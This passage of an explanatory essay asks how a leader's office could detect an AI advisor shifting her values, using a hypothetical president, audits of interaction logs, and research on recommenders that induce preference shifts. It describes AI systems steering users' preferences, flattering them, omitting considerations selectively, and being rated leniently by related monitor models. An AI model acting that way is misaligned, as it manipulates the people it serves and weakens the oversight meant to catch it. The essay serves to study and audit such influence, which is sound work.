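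A simulation made by an AI system therefore needs its own check. Moreau's office could hold back some decisions she made before the advisor arrived and test whether the simulation predicts them better than a simple guess from her party and age. It should also use a model from a different developer than the advisor's, because two systems with similar training may share leanings, and the simulated Moreau would then agree with the advisor for reasons unrelated to her. Because Moreau is a public figure, a recently trained model may also have learned from her latest speeches, so that its simulation of last year's Moreau already contains this year's drift.

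No test so far checks whether a simulation can predict what Moreau would have decided without the advisor, which is what the office most needs to know. *Identity from the Outside* points out that the survey results show how well simulations reproduce recorded answers, and that the comparison does not follow people over time. A simulation built from January's records estimates how Moreau, as she was in January, would answer December's question. Even without the advisor, she would have lived through the same recession, elections and family events, and might have changed her mind on her own.

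### Which path counts as the leader's own?

To say how far the advisor has moved Moreau, her office has to choose a path to compare her with. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) face the same choice in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, which studies the software that picks the videos or posts a person sees. They argue that a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement has an incentive to change its users' preferences, since some preferences make people easier to keep engaged.

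Their remedy is to score the recommender by more than its users' current satisfaction. The score also includes how much users would have enjoyed the same items with the preferences they started with, and with the preferences they would have developed if nobody had steered them. The researchers call these unsteered changes natural preference shifts. Ideally, these would be the changes in someone who could see and take in all the available content. Since no such person exists, the researchers approximate these shifts with a recommender that picks items at random.

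The researchers tested the idea on simulated users, whose preferences the software could read directly. An ordinary recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 by users' current preferences, −0.08 by the preferences they started with, and −1.09 by their natural preferences. When the researchers added the scores for initial and natural preferences to its training goal, the recommender scored 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57 on the same three measures. Users of the ordinary recommender would have looked more satisfied in any survey of their current opinions because the recommender had changed what satisfied them. A president's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that her advisor is serving her well.

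The results may not carry over to real people. The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation would benefit the recommender, and they trained their prediction model on 7,500 simulated histories, while a president's office has one history of one person. The scores also depend on whether users are compared with their starting preferences or with the preferences they would have developed naturally. In the simulation, natural preferences drifted in the opposite direction from the recommender's push, so a comparison with starting preferences alone would have counted this natural change as damage. Carroll and colleagues combine the two comparisons to hedge against choosing the wrong one, and warn against a system that tries to keep people's preferences fixed.

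Kanwal and Tran propose limiting the AI system's influence instead of scoring it, an approach they call bounded influence. They define a reference path as the way a person's preferences would have developed under some other arrangement. The gap at each moment is the distance between the preferences expected with the AI system and those expected on the reference path. One limit applies to the gap at any moment, and another to the sum of the gaps over time. A gap of 6 points over 12 monthly readings adds up to 72, the same as a gap of 12 points over six readings, so the second limit can catch a small influence that persists. Kanwal and Tran describe the first limit as one on the speed of change, but as written it caps the size of the gap, so the gap could open in a single day if it stayed under the cap.

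They leave the reference path open, because the right one depends on the setting. It might be minimal intervention by the AI system or, in a school, what a human tutor would have done. For a president, this choice can decide the result. In December, Moreau would open 56% of the forest to mining before hearing any advice. Suppose that her office allows a gap of 8 points at any moment:

| Reference path | What Moreau would want in December | Gap from her actual 56% | Within the limit? |
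|---|---|---|---|
| Her own answer in January, unchanged | 40% | 16 points | No |
| Briefings on randomly chosen subjects | 45% | 11 points | No |
| The same change as the unadvised governors | 50% | 6 points | Yes |
| Her previous human adviser, who favoured mining | 60% | 4 points | Yes |

Her answer is the same in every row, but the advisor breaks the limit in the first two and stays within it in the others. The last row implies that the advisor held her back from mining. The figures in the middle column are also estimates, and only the first comes from her own record. An office that sees the results first could pick a reference path that clears or condemns the advisor, so it should choose the path before the advisor arrives and write down why.

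A path chosen early can still be a bad standard. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparison with no intervention works badly when a person's existing path already contains harm, such as discrimination, addiction or violence. If Moreau had taken office despising a minority, and a year of conversations with the advisor had led her to treat its members fairly, she would have ended up far from every path she might have taken without it. A limit on influence would flag that change just as it flagged her change of heart about the forest.

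## What can logs of the conversations reveal?

Baselines and unadvised decisions can show that President Moreau has changed, and the interaction log can show what her advisor told her in the meantime. If her own first answer on opening forests to mining rose from 40% to 56% over a year, an auditor could read everything the advisor told her about forests in that time. The advisor may have argued for mining from the start, or begun to favour it only after she did. If it hardly mentioned the subject, her change probably had another cause.

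No published audit of a head of government's log appears to exist. Evidence on what an audit can find comes from one large study of consumers' conversations, and evidence on whether leaders' logs survive comes from news reports, official letters and a court case. The figures for Moreau are again invented.

### What a useful log holds

A transcript of questions and answers isn't enough, because a developer can change overnight how a chatbot answers. In a letter to Donald Trump published by House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), Democratic Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia wrote that Elon Musk had adjusted his chatbot Grok to stop it giving "politically correct" responses, and that it praised Hitler in July 2025 as a result. Someone who had kept only their Grok transcripts from that month would have the strange answers but no record of the adjustment.

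An auditor of Moreau's advisor would want all of the following:

| What the log holds | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Her exact questions, with dates and who typed them | See how she framed an issue, and separate her questions from her staff's |
| Every answer in full, including drafts she rejected | Measure slant, and look for options the advisor never offered |
| The model's version and settings | Check whether the answers changed after an update |
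| Hidden instructions | Find out whether somebody told the advisor to favour a view |
| Stored memory and retrieved documents | Check whether the advisor fitted its answers to what it had learned about her |
| What she did next | Compare the advice with her decisions and speeches |

Hidden instructions are text that the developer or Moreau's office places before each conversation, and she doesn't normally see them. Stored memory is information the advisor keeps from one conversation to the next.

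No single organisation holds all of this. The developer has the model's version and its own instructions, but doesn't see what happens in Cabinet. Moreau's office knows what she decided, but may not be able to see the developer's instructions. Old conversations can also be deleted. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, says it keeps conversations from its consumer service only for a limited period. The office therefore has to save its own copy from the first day, and its contract should oblige the developer to supply the rest.

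### Measuring slant

Suppose the advisor answered 400 questions about public land in a year and recommended development in 70% of them. That rate isn't evidence of slant by itself, because Moreau may have asked mostly about sites that were good for mining, or the facts may have favoured mining that year.

The auditor can separate these explanations by replaying her questions. He asks the same version of the model 40 of them, ten times each, first without hidden instructions or memory, then with the instructions, then with both. If the advisor recommends development in 52% of answers with neither, 54% with the instructions and 71% with both, the memory accounts for most of the lean toward development. Ten answers to one question aren't independent, so he should also compare the results question by question. If adding the memory raised the share for 31 of the 40 questions and lowered it for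 the other nine, a split that uneven would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand.

The memory may contain good reasons for the difference. Moreau might have told the advisor in the spring that unemployment had reached 17%, and a competent advisor would take that into account. So the auditor can delete her opinions from a copy of the memory, leave the facts, and replay the questions. If the share falls back to 54%, the advisor was probably telling her what she wanted to hear. If it stays near 71%, the facts explain the difference. These replays require the old version of the model. Developers retire models, so the office should either secure long-term access or run the replays every few months.

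An auditor can test for a slant in the model itself by putting the same questions to systems from other developers. If three other systems, given the same facts, recommend development in 45 to 55% of cases and Moreau's advisor does so in 71%, the gap suggests a slant in her advisor. This is the most useful check if she fears that the advisor's owner has an interest in the answer. But if all four recommend development about 70% of the time, the comparison can't show whether the sites are good or the systems share a slant, and the auditor will need human experts to judge a sample.

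### Tracing a phrase or a priority

In a June speech, Moreau calls the forest an "underused asset." The auditor finds the phrase in one of the advisor's answers from March and in none of Moreau's earlier speeches. She could still have picked it up elsewhere, such as from a ministry paper or a mining company's advertisement, and the advisor may have picked it up from the same place.

A search for many phrases is more informative. Suppose 60 unusual phrases occur both in the log and in the president's speeches that year. In 25 cases the phrase appears first in her own questions or speeches, so the advisor probably copied her. Another 20 appeared in newspapers or official papers before either of them used it. That leaves 15 that may have passed from the advisor to the president. The auditor can then run the same search on the speeches of a minister who doesn't use the advisor. If it finds a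 dozen such phrases, politicians and chatbots are probably drawing on the same sources, and the president's 15 are only weak evidence that the advisor influenced her.

Moreau's questions are better evidence of her priorities than borrowed phrases. She types them in private, often in a hurry and without a speechwriter, so the log is a dated record of what she thought worth asking. Suppose 30 of her 90 questions about land in the first quarter concerned the condition of the forest or its wildlife, and only 9 of 90 did in the last quarter. A drop that large is very unlikely to be chance, though a new survey might have answered most of what she wanted to know.

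If the advisor stopped mentioning wildlife in April and Moreau stopped asking about it in July, the advisor may have influenced her. If she stopped first, the advisor may have been following her. Neither order is proof, since a recession could have affected both of them at different speeds. A baseline may show that her answers changed between January and December, but a log can narrow that to a few weeks and show what she was reading at the time.

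### An audit of 1.5 million conversations

The largest audit of this kind is *Who's in Charge?*, in which Sharma and colleagues examined consumers' conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for the three kinds of distortion described earlier, which affect a person's beliefs, value judgements and actions. They could not see whether a distortion had happened, so they rated each conversation for its potential to cause one.

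The ratings are none, mild, moderate and severe. For value judgements, "none" means the chatbot helped the user clarify their own values and offered several perspectives. In a mild case, the user occasionally asks for the chatbot's opinion on values but keeps the final say. In a moderate case, the user regularly treats the chatbot as the judge of right and wrong, for example by asking it whether they are a good person. In a severe case, the user systematically hands moral judgement over to the chatbot and may say they trust only its ethical guidance.

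The 1.5 million conversations were too many for people to read, so the researchers used AI models to rate them. A small Claude model first removed conversations where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. The researchers checked both models against human ratings of a test set. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating, and the small model kept almost 90% of the conversations that had moderate or severe potential or showed other warning signs, such as acute distress.

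That is reassuring about large errors, but less so about rare ones. A rating of "severe" where the human chose "moderate" counts as a match within one level. Severe cases are also so rare that even a tiny error rate matters. Suppose 1 in 4,000 conversations is truly severe, and the model identifies all of them but wrongly rates another 1 in 4,000 as severe. The reported rate would be 1 in 2,000, and half of the severe ratings would be wrong, even though the model would agree with human raters almost every time.

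According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, severe potential occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind. In this sample, the rate for value judgements implies around 700 conversations with severe potential.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software. The figure for legal and government topics was about 3%, according to a chart accompanying Anthropic's summary. An office that compared Moreau's log with the average consumer's would raise too many alarms, because the average includes so many programmers.

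The severe ratings would probably miss drift like Moreau's, because a president is unlikely to type that she trusts only a chatbot's ethical guidance. A year of answers that begin with mining revenue would look like ordinary briefings, and most would be rated none or mild, since she asked the questions and made the decisions. If she held 20 conversations a day on 300 days, the log would hold 6,000. At the consumer rates, about three would be severe for value judgements and about 86 mild. An auditor would do better to check whether the mild conversations lean in a common direction than to read the three severe ones closely.

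The researchers also rated the severity of four circumstances: the user treats the chatbot as an authority, is emotionally attached to it, depends on it to function, or is in a vulnerable state. Potential for distortion rose with the severity of each one. Some signs of dependence could appear in a leader's log, such as bringing every problem to the advisor or becoming distressed when it is unavailable.

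### Potential and actual change

Sharma and colleagues explain their measure with the example of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about the illness. The doctor could therefore override what the patient wants. Whether that happens depends on how the doctor behaves and what the patient wants, which an observer can't determine from a transcript. A chatbot that settles a moral question for someone could override that person's wishes in the same way, but it may have settled the question just as the person would have.

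Transcripts sometimes contain signs that harm occurred, such as regret over a message already sent. The researchers found such signs involving beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and involving actions in 0.018% (about 270), but none involving value judgements. They warn that these figures are probably too low, since a person who regrets following advice may never return to the chatbot to say so.

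The zero is the most important number here for value drift, and it has two possible explanations. Ordinary conversations may seldom change anyone's values, or the method may miss such changes because it depends largely on people saying that something went wrong, and a person whose values have changed may not think so. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. If the same method found no drift in Moreau's log, that would therefore be weak evidence that she hadn't drifted.

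Approval is also a poor guide. The unusually high approval for flagged conversations, mentioned earlier, comes from a separate sample in which users rated replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. There, approval fell below the usual rate when there were signs that people had actually made value judgements or taken actions that were not their own, but it stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them. If Moreau's office asked her to rate the advisor's answers, her ratings might fall only after she had begun to regret following it.

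In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Two new Claude models came out around then, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to them. Different people may have begun to leave ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal matters. Better models could also raise the rate without any increase in worrying conversations. If 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying, the rate is 2%. If users then file 300 fewer complaints about simple mistakes, the same 20 make up 2.9% of the remaining 700. Moreau's log could mislead an auditor in the same way if her staff took over her technical questions and left her only the political ones.

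The study's largest gap for this purpose is that the researchers could not follow one person from week to week, because privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations. They could see that many of the conversations with potential to distort beliefs became more extreme, but only because the change happened within one transcript. Moreau's change would be spread over thousands of transcripts. In any one of them, the advisor might have a good reason to mention revenue before wildlife, and a reader would have no cause to object. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards mostly work on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time, and it suggests studying users instead. A leader's office can do this more easily than a company with millions of customers, because it has only one user, who can consent.

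### Whether leaders' logs survive

In 2025, the magazine New Scientist used freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT exchanges that Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, had held in his official capacity. He had asked why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience, and what terms such as "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant. These requests for information reveal little about his values, although the question about businesses presupposes that they should adopt AI faster. His personal exchanges stayed private, which is reasonable, but politicians may well talk more about what matters to them in personal exchanges than in official ones.

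Much less is public about Trump's use of Grok. *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), a TIME article published on 1 October 2026, describes his meeting with Musk in the Oval Office in December 2025. According to the passage, quoted in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026), Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. He also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official who was present recalled Grok answering that Maduro was deeply unpopular and many Venezuelans would likely celebrate. The next month Trump ordered the mission to seize Maduro, and celebrations broke out in the streets. Officials said Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

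*Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that no evidence has emerged that Grok determined the operation. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats when he asked Grok. The log would show how he worded his question and whether he asked about the risks, but not whether he had already made up his mind, unless he told the chatbot. A single evening of questions couldn't demonstrate drift, though a president who thinks a chatbot is ingenious is likely to consult it again.

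Raskin and Garcia's letter, dated 28 October, told Trump that his and his staff's chatbot conversations belong to the United States and that the White House must preserve them. House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Ranking Members Robert Garcia and Jamie Raskin Demand White House Preserve Trump’s* (2026) announced the demand and a request for a closed-door briefing. The request covers much of what an auditor would need, including the logging and monitoring of conversations and whether vendors can keep them or train models on them, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records*. The lawmakers also want to know about Trump's use of chatbots in front of people outside government, such as Musk, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats After Report He Asked AI How Venezuelans* (2026). If the December conversation ran on Musk's own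 account, the White House may never have had a copy.

The lawmakers asked for the briefing by 11 November. No public report of a briefing or a reply to their letter appears to have come out by 1 December. A White House official had told Politico that the administration preserves all records the law requires. In the week of the deadline, the White House warned that the Democrats' planned investigations of the administration might amount to "blatant criminality", as KSL's *The Latest* reports, but this general warning did not address chatbots. Democrats will gain the power to issue subpoenas when they take control of both houses of Congress on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). They could then try to compel an answer.

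### A disputed records law

The White House's assurance depends on what the law requires, which is in dispute. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 made a president's official records public property. On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the act is unconstitutional and that the president need not follow it. The Spokesman-Review's *Justice Dept. says the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional* also quotes a White House spokeswoman, who promised a rigorous records programme and said staff could not delete emails or documents from the White House system.

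A White House memorandum followed on 2 April. Schiff (2026) and fellow senators wrote to the White House that the two documents would lead staff to destroy records unlawfully. Staff no longer had to keep text messages unless these were the "sole record of official decision-making", according to Axios' *Inside Trump's assault on public records* (2026). A similar rule for chatbots would make drift harder to detect. Conversations that gradually change a leader's priorities usually contain no decision, so staff would be allowed to delete them.

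In May a federal judge, John Bates, ordered most White House offices and senior aides to obey the act while the case continues. IBTimes UK's *Is the Presidential Records Act Unconstitutional?* reports that his order leaves out Trump because courts generally can't restrain a president's official conduct. Aides must still keep any record Trump creates and passes to them. An aide who types the president's question into a chatbot must therefore save the question, but the order doesn't cover a conversation Trump holds alone on his own phone. The administration appealed, and its lawyers were to argue on 16 October that White House papers belong to Trump, according to KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026). Foretek's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* (2026) reports that the judges pressed the government's lawyer hard on the limits of that claim. The court does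 not appear to have ruled by 1 December.

Ordinary federal agencies have clearer guidance. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that the National Archives says agencies should keep records of their AI use and its results when they rely on it to make decisions. So junior officials may leave a fuller log than the president does.

### What a log leaves out

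A complete official log can still miss the conversations that matter. In January 2026 Trump posted screenshots suggesting that he had used a disappearing-message app to talk to foreign leaders, according to the watchdog group American Oversight's complaint *Demanding Answers on Trump’s Apparent Use of Auto-Deleting, Signal-Like Messaging App* (2026). Those messages were to people, but a leader could also use a chatbot on a private phone. If Moreau takes her doubts about the forest to a private chatbot and uses the official advisor only for statistics, an audit of the official log will find that the advisor had no influence on her values. A sudden drop in political questions in the log would be a warning sign, and so would phrases typical of chatbots that appear in her speeches but not in the log.

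The log would contain Moreau's opinions of her allies, her fears and the arguments that persuade her, which would make it even more valuable to a foreign intelligence service than her sealed baseline. Only a few people with security clearance could therefore read it, and the public would have to trust them. Secrecy also restricts the comparison with other systems, because an auditor can't send classified questions to three other companies. He would need copies of their models running on government computers, or would have to leave out the most sensitive questions.

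Checking an advisor's answers for errors won't reveal that it has chosen true statements selectively. In the number puzzle described earlier, correct examples kept people from discovering the rule. Grok's reported answer about Maduro seems to have been accurate, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would pass it. But a decision to seize a foreign president also depends on the law, the likely deaths and who will govern afterwards. The same is true of Moreau's decision about the forest. To find omissions, the auditor needs a list of what a full briefing would contain, which experts should write before they see the advisor's answers. If they list ten considerations and the advisor regularly covers the same six, the four it omits may all favor the same side.

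Even experts can't list every relevant consideration, and they have leanings of their own. An advisor can't mention them all in every answer, so a few omissions are normal. The evidence that the advisor has a leaning is stronger if it leaves out wildlife in 300 of 400 answers when other systems, given the same questions, leave it out in 100.

Few offices could pay people to read 6,000 conversations a year, so an AI system would probably do most of the reading. In Sharma and colleagues' study, Claude models rated conversations with Claude. If a model tends to start discussions of land with revenue, a related model may rate that start as neutral. A system from another developer may avoid this problem, but people should still read a random sample of the conversations that the AI system didn't flag. If it missed a problem in 1 out of every 70 of them, a sample of 200 would contain about three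 missed problems on average, with about a 1 in 18 chance of containing none.

Moreau may also speak differently if she knows an auditor will read the logs. In the appeal over presidential records, the Trump administration argued that keeping everything could discourage advisers from speaking honestly to the president. Until this year, presidents had complied with the Presidential Records Act for decades and still received advice, so the argument can't be decisive. It has more force for a leader thinking aloud with a chatbot, because she may be testing views that she would never defend. If she expects somebody to read them, she may stop or move to her private phone, and the official log will look cleaner because those conversations are missing.

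The auditor could ease some of this pressure by reporting counts and summaries without letting anyone read the conversations. Sharma and colleagues did this with software that grouped similar conversations and described each group. The method protects consumers because each summary covers many people, but a summary of Moreau's log would describe only her. Her office would still have to restrict who may see it, and she would need to agree to those limits before asking her first question.

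## What can trusted people notice?

An interaction log covers only the time President Moreau spends with her advisor. A confidant also sees her at dinner, in the car and after a bad day in parliament. Three historical cases show what people close to a leader noticed and what they did about it. Studies of dementia patients and students measure how well relatives and friends detect change. None of this evidence involves AI advisors, and the figures for Moreau are again invented.

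### What records leave out

Suppose Moreau's confidant is Ines, who ran her first campaign and has no job in her government. In January, Moreau agonises for a week over a mining lease and rings Ines twice before signing. In December, she signs a similar lease in five minutes and mentions it to Ines as an afterthought. The official record contains two approvals, and a questionnaire might show the same choice both times. Only Ines knows that the first decision troubled Moreau and the second didn't. Moreau may have stopped caring about the forest or become used to signing leases.

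Some changes are things a leader stops doing, and these are easy to miss in written records. If Moreau voiced her doubts about mining only to friends, no record will show that she has stopped. Her official diary lists her meetings, but not her calls to the retired forester she used to ring before every decision about land. Ines may also notice that Moreau no longer asks after her driver's children, or that she now says "underused asset" without the mocking tone she once used.

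Each of these signs could have an innocent explanation, such as exhaustion or a death in the family. A single sign is reason for Ines to ask a question. If several signs persist for months and concern the same subject, Moreau's office has reason to repeat the baseline questions early and read the log entries on that subject.

### Clementine Churchill's letter

On 27 June 1940, Clementine Churchill wrote to her husband Winston, who had been prime minister for less than seven weeks. France had collapsed and a German invasion seemed imminent. She passed on a warning from a devoted friend on his staff that colleagues and subordinates might come to dislike him for his "rough, sarcastic, and overbearing manner". The friend said that Churchill's private secretaries put up with it and shrugged once they had escaped, and that he treated suggestions with such contempt that soon nobody would make any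 (International Churchill Society, 2020).

Clementine then added an observation of her own, that he was "not so kind as you used to be". She was one of the few people who could compare his temper that June with how he had treated his staff over decades. She also reminded him of a French maxim he used to quote, that one rules over souls only by staying calm. She was holding him to his own earlier standard, which she knew from memory rather than from a recorded baseline.

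The friend took his worry to her rather than to the prime minister. She wrote that he could sack everyone except the King, the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Speaker. He could not sack her either, but she still hesitated to raise the problem. In a postscript that appears in Letters of Note's *You are not so kind as you used to be*, she told him that she had first written the letter the previous Sunday and torn it up.

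Nobody knows whether Clementine's letter changed Churchill's behaviour, and no reply exists. Many people who served him during the war later recorded their love for him, but from this the Churchills' daughter Mary could only suppose that he had taken the letter to heart. The letter is good evidence that a spouse can notice a change in a leader's conduct. It is weaker evidence that one can notice a change in values, since Clementine did not suggest that he wanted different things, and the friend blamed the strain.

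### Louis Howe and Franklin Roosevelt

David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who trained as a neurologist, describes "hubris syndrome" in *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen* (2010). The pattern includes recklessness, contempt for other people's advice and growing isolation. He believes that holding power causes it in people with no earlier psychiatric illness, and that it tends to fade when they lose power. He leaves open whether it is a disorder or an occupational hazard. Either way, a confidant may notice changes that come from holding office rather than from an AI advisor.

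Owen found that several leaders had someone close to them who kept such traits in check, whom he calls a "toe-holder". In The Conversation's *Hubris, power and the correct way to topple dictators*, he explains that a toe-holder is someone who works with the leader and holds them back, rather than a mentor. The term comes from Louis Howe, who advised Franklin Roosevelt from Roosevelt's days as a New York state senator and had a room in his homes and later in the White House. Howe called Roosevelt a "damned fool" to his face and described his own job as supplying the toe-holds.

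Howe died in April 1936. The following February, after a landslide re-election, Roosevelt announced a plan to enlarge the Supreme Court to 15 judges so that it would stop blocking his New Deal programme. The Senate rejected the plan by 70 votes to 20, even though it had 76 Democrats. Owen thinks Howe's death is probably the best single explanation for Roosevelt's misjudgement.

That is an inference from one death and one mistake. Owen quotes Jeff Shesol, who wrote a book about the episode. Shesol argues that ego played a part, but that Roosevelt had also reasoned his way to the plan at a time when many Americans agreed that something had to be done about the Court. Owen's later chapter in *Heads of Government, ‘Toe-Holders’ and Time Limits* (2018) credits Roosevelt's secretary Missy LeHand and his wife Eleanor with the same protective role as Howe. Both outlived Howe, so his absence may explain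 less than the speech suggests.

Howe's recorded outbursts were about particular ideas, and he could call an idea stupid without noticing that the president had changed. But someone who argues with a leader for decades learns which objections work. If Ines could always stop Moreau by mentioning the villages downstream of a mine, and one day the argument has no effect, she has noticed a change that may not appear in any document.

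### How well relatives detect change

People are fairly accurate judges of the values of those they know well. *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five* (Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues, 2014) compared people's ratings of their own values with ratings by others. The typical correlation was 0.47, close to the 0.51 for personality traits.

Detecting a change in a leader's values is harder than describing them, because it means comparing two descriptions that each contain errors. Suppose Ines rates Moreau's concern for nature out of ten and is typically off by one point. Her ratings are accurate enough to distinguish Moreau from a politician who deserves a three. But if the errors are independent, the difference between her January and December ratings is typically off by about 1.4 points (√2), so she could easily miss a real change of one point.

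Nguyen, Syed and DeYoung (2022), in *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits*, followed 259 American students for a year and a half, collecting ratings from the students and from friends, relatives and others who knew them. The two sets of ratings agreed well at the start. But on 17 measures of change, the students' ratings did not correlate significantly with the others', and relatives did no better than friends. The study can't show who was right. Older adults, who are closer in age to most leaders, may be easier to read. Nguyen and colleagues report that Oltmanns, Jackson and Oltmanns (2020), in *Personality change*, found strong agreement over time among 1,630 of them. *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change* (2026) found that most effects of life events appeared either in people's own reports or in those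 of others, but not in both. Moreau and Ines might therefore each notice changes that the other misses.

Relatives do much better than the person concerned when a disease damages self-awareness. Saxon, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Cognition and behaviour in frontotemporal dementia with and without amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, studied people with behavioural frontotemporal dementia, which can make them impulsive, apathetic or cold. They asked 15 patients how much they had changed and put the same question to their caregivers. On the scale they used, higher scores mean more change:

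| Kind of change | Patients' median score | Caregivers' median score |
|---|---|---|
| Apathy | 1 | 38 |
| Loss of inhibition | 0 | 19 |
| Problems with planning and self-control | 8 | 41 |

A healthy president is unlikely to be that unaware, so the gap between Moreau's account and Ines's should be smaller. Moreau may know that she has changed but disagree with Ines about whether it matters.

Early change is also hard for relatives to see. In *Differential Patterns of Domain-Specific Cognitive Complaints and Awareness Across the Alzheimer's Disease*, reports from people close to the patients distinguished the stages of Alzheimer's disease better than the patients' own reports did, but they couldn't identify people who had the disease's typical protein build-up and no symptoms yet. A confidant may likewise notice slow drift only after it has gone far.

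Some changes in a person strike relatives much more than other changes do. *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2015) surveyed 248 relatives and friends of people with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement. The survey asked how much the patient had changed in moral traits, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, and in other traits, such as curiosity, energy and humour. It also asked whether the patient still seemed to be the same person underneath or ever seemed like a stranger.

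Moral change predicted the feeling that the patient was no longer the same person far better than anything else did. Its standardised coefficient was 0.73, compared with 0.15 for loss of language (zero would mean no relationship). Memory loss and changes in the other traits, including humour, had no measurable effect. So if Moreau's jokes change, Ines may not feel that Moreau has become a different person.

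These results suggest that Ines would react most strongly if Moreau became dishonest or cruel. But a president can come to rank revenue above forests while remaining as honest, loyal and kind as ever, and her friends may say she hasn't changed. The survey also measured impressions at one moment and didn't check whether they were accurate. Strohminger and Nichols found that relationships had deteriorated most where the patient seemed like a different person. If leaders' friendships work the same way, the people who feel the change most may be the first to stop visiting.

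### How confidants fail

The relatives in these studies only had to fill in a questionnaire for researchers. Telling a president, or anyone else, that she has changed takes more courage. In 1919 the people closest to US president Woodrow Wilson noticed his illness early and then hid how serious it was.

Wilson was touring the country to win support for the League of Nations. On 25 September, after a speech in Colorado, his wife Edith found him severely nauseated, with his facial muscles twitching uncontrollably (PBS). His doctor, Cary Grayson, had seen the left side of Wilson's face droop. Grayson (1919) writes in *Woodrow Wilson Stroke* that he insisted on cancelling the tour over Wilson's strenuous objections. Up to this point, Wilson's confidants had noticed his symptoms and responded well.

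On 2 October a stroke paralysed Wilson's left side. Grayson told Edith and Wilson's daughter Margaret the diagnosis without reservation. Two days later, when a quick recovery looked unlikely, all the consulting doctors wanted to give the public a full statement. Grayson issued only general statements because, he said, Wilson showed signs of improvement and Edith was "absolutely opposed to any other course". According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How Edith Wilson Kept Herself—and Her Husband—in the White House*, Edith told visitors that her husband was mentally as sharp as ever and merely exhausted, and offered to pass on messages. She and Grayson also thought it best not to tell Wilson how ill he was, according to the University of Arizona Libraries.

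On 6 October the secretary of state, Robert Lansing, suggested to the Cabinet that the vice president should take over. Klein recounts that Grayson refused to sign a declaration of disability and insisted that Wilson's mind was clear. He may have believed it, since his notes describe a patient in full command of his faculties. But he was Wilson's doctor, his protector and the main witness to his fitness, and Edith's position also depended on Wilson remaining president. Value drift differs from a stroke, but a confidant who noticed it would have similar reasons to keep quiet.

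People close to a leader can also make things worse. Owen believes that George W. Bush had nobody to check his hubris over Iraq and that his vice president, Dick Cheney, increased it. A confidant who needs the leader's favour may flatter her as much as any chatbot. One who had always wanted the mines would call Moreau's new priorities a sign of maturity.

Confidants also leave for ordinary reasons. Owen thinks that the British prime minister David Lloyd George lost an important check in 1921, when his colleague Andrew Bonar Law resigned because of ill health, and that Margaret Thatcher lost one when William Whitelaw left her Cabinet two years before her fall. An AI advisor could fill such a gap without anyone deciding that it should, and it could also displace a confidant who is still there. Moreau might ask it a question at midnight because Ines is asleep, and talk the matter through before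 the two friends meet. Ines then hears Moreau's conclusions instead of the doubts she used to hear. This is conjecture, though it fits the shift away from human listeners that Shi and colleagues found among ChatGPT users.

Finally, the confidant may consult the same AI system as the leader. Suppose Moreau and Ines both wanted to open 40% of a forest to mining in January. By December Moreau wants 56%, and Ines, after a year of asking the same system about the news, wants 50%. Compared with Ines's current view, Moreau seems to have moved only 6 points, when she has moved 16. Ines may tell her in good faith that she has hardly changed, and Moreau would find this more convincing than the same reassurance from the advisor.

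### Making the role work

Owen's speech ends by calling for informal peer review of leaders. His later chapter argues for time limits on office and suggests that assessments every five years might protect companies from hubristic chief executives. A time limit would restrict how long an advisor could influence one leader, although her successor might use the same advisor. The arrangement proposed below is more specific. It draws on the historical cases and the research on relatives, none of which tested it as a whole.

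Moreau should give Ines a mandate before the advisor arrives. She could sign a letter that asks Ines to tell her about any change in her, names the changes she most wants to hear about, and promises that Ines will not lose access for unwelcome remarks. Even Clementine Churchill, the prime minister's wife, tore up her first letter criticizing her husband, and a standing invitation might have made it easier to send. If Moreau later resents the criticism, Ines can show her the signed request. Moreau could still end the arrangement, but the letter could require her to explain why to whoever holds the sealed baseline. The mandate would let Ines speak to Moreau but not block her decisions, which would require formal powers.

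The conversations should follow a schedule, so that Ines doesn't need a crisis or unusual courage to raise a concern. A cancelled meeting would then be a warning sign. They should also take place in person, because staff or an AI system might have written any message from Moreau's office. Most people who wanted to see Wilson were content to do their business in writing, through his wife. Ines could ask the same few questions each time, such as who Moreau has consulted about her hardest decision and what still worries her about it.

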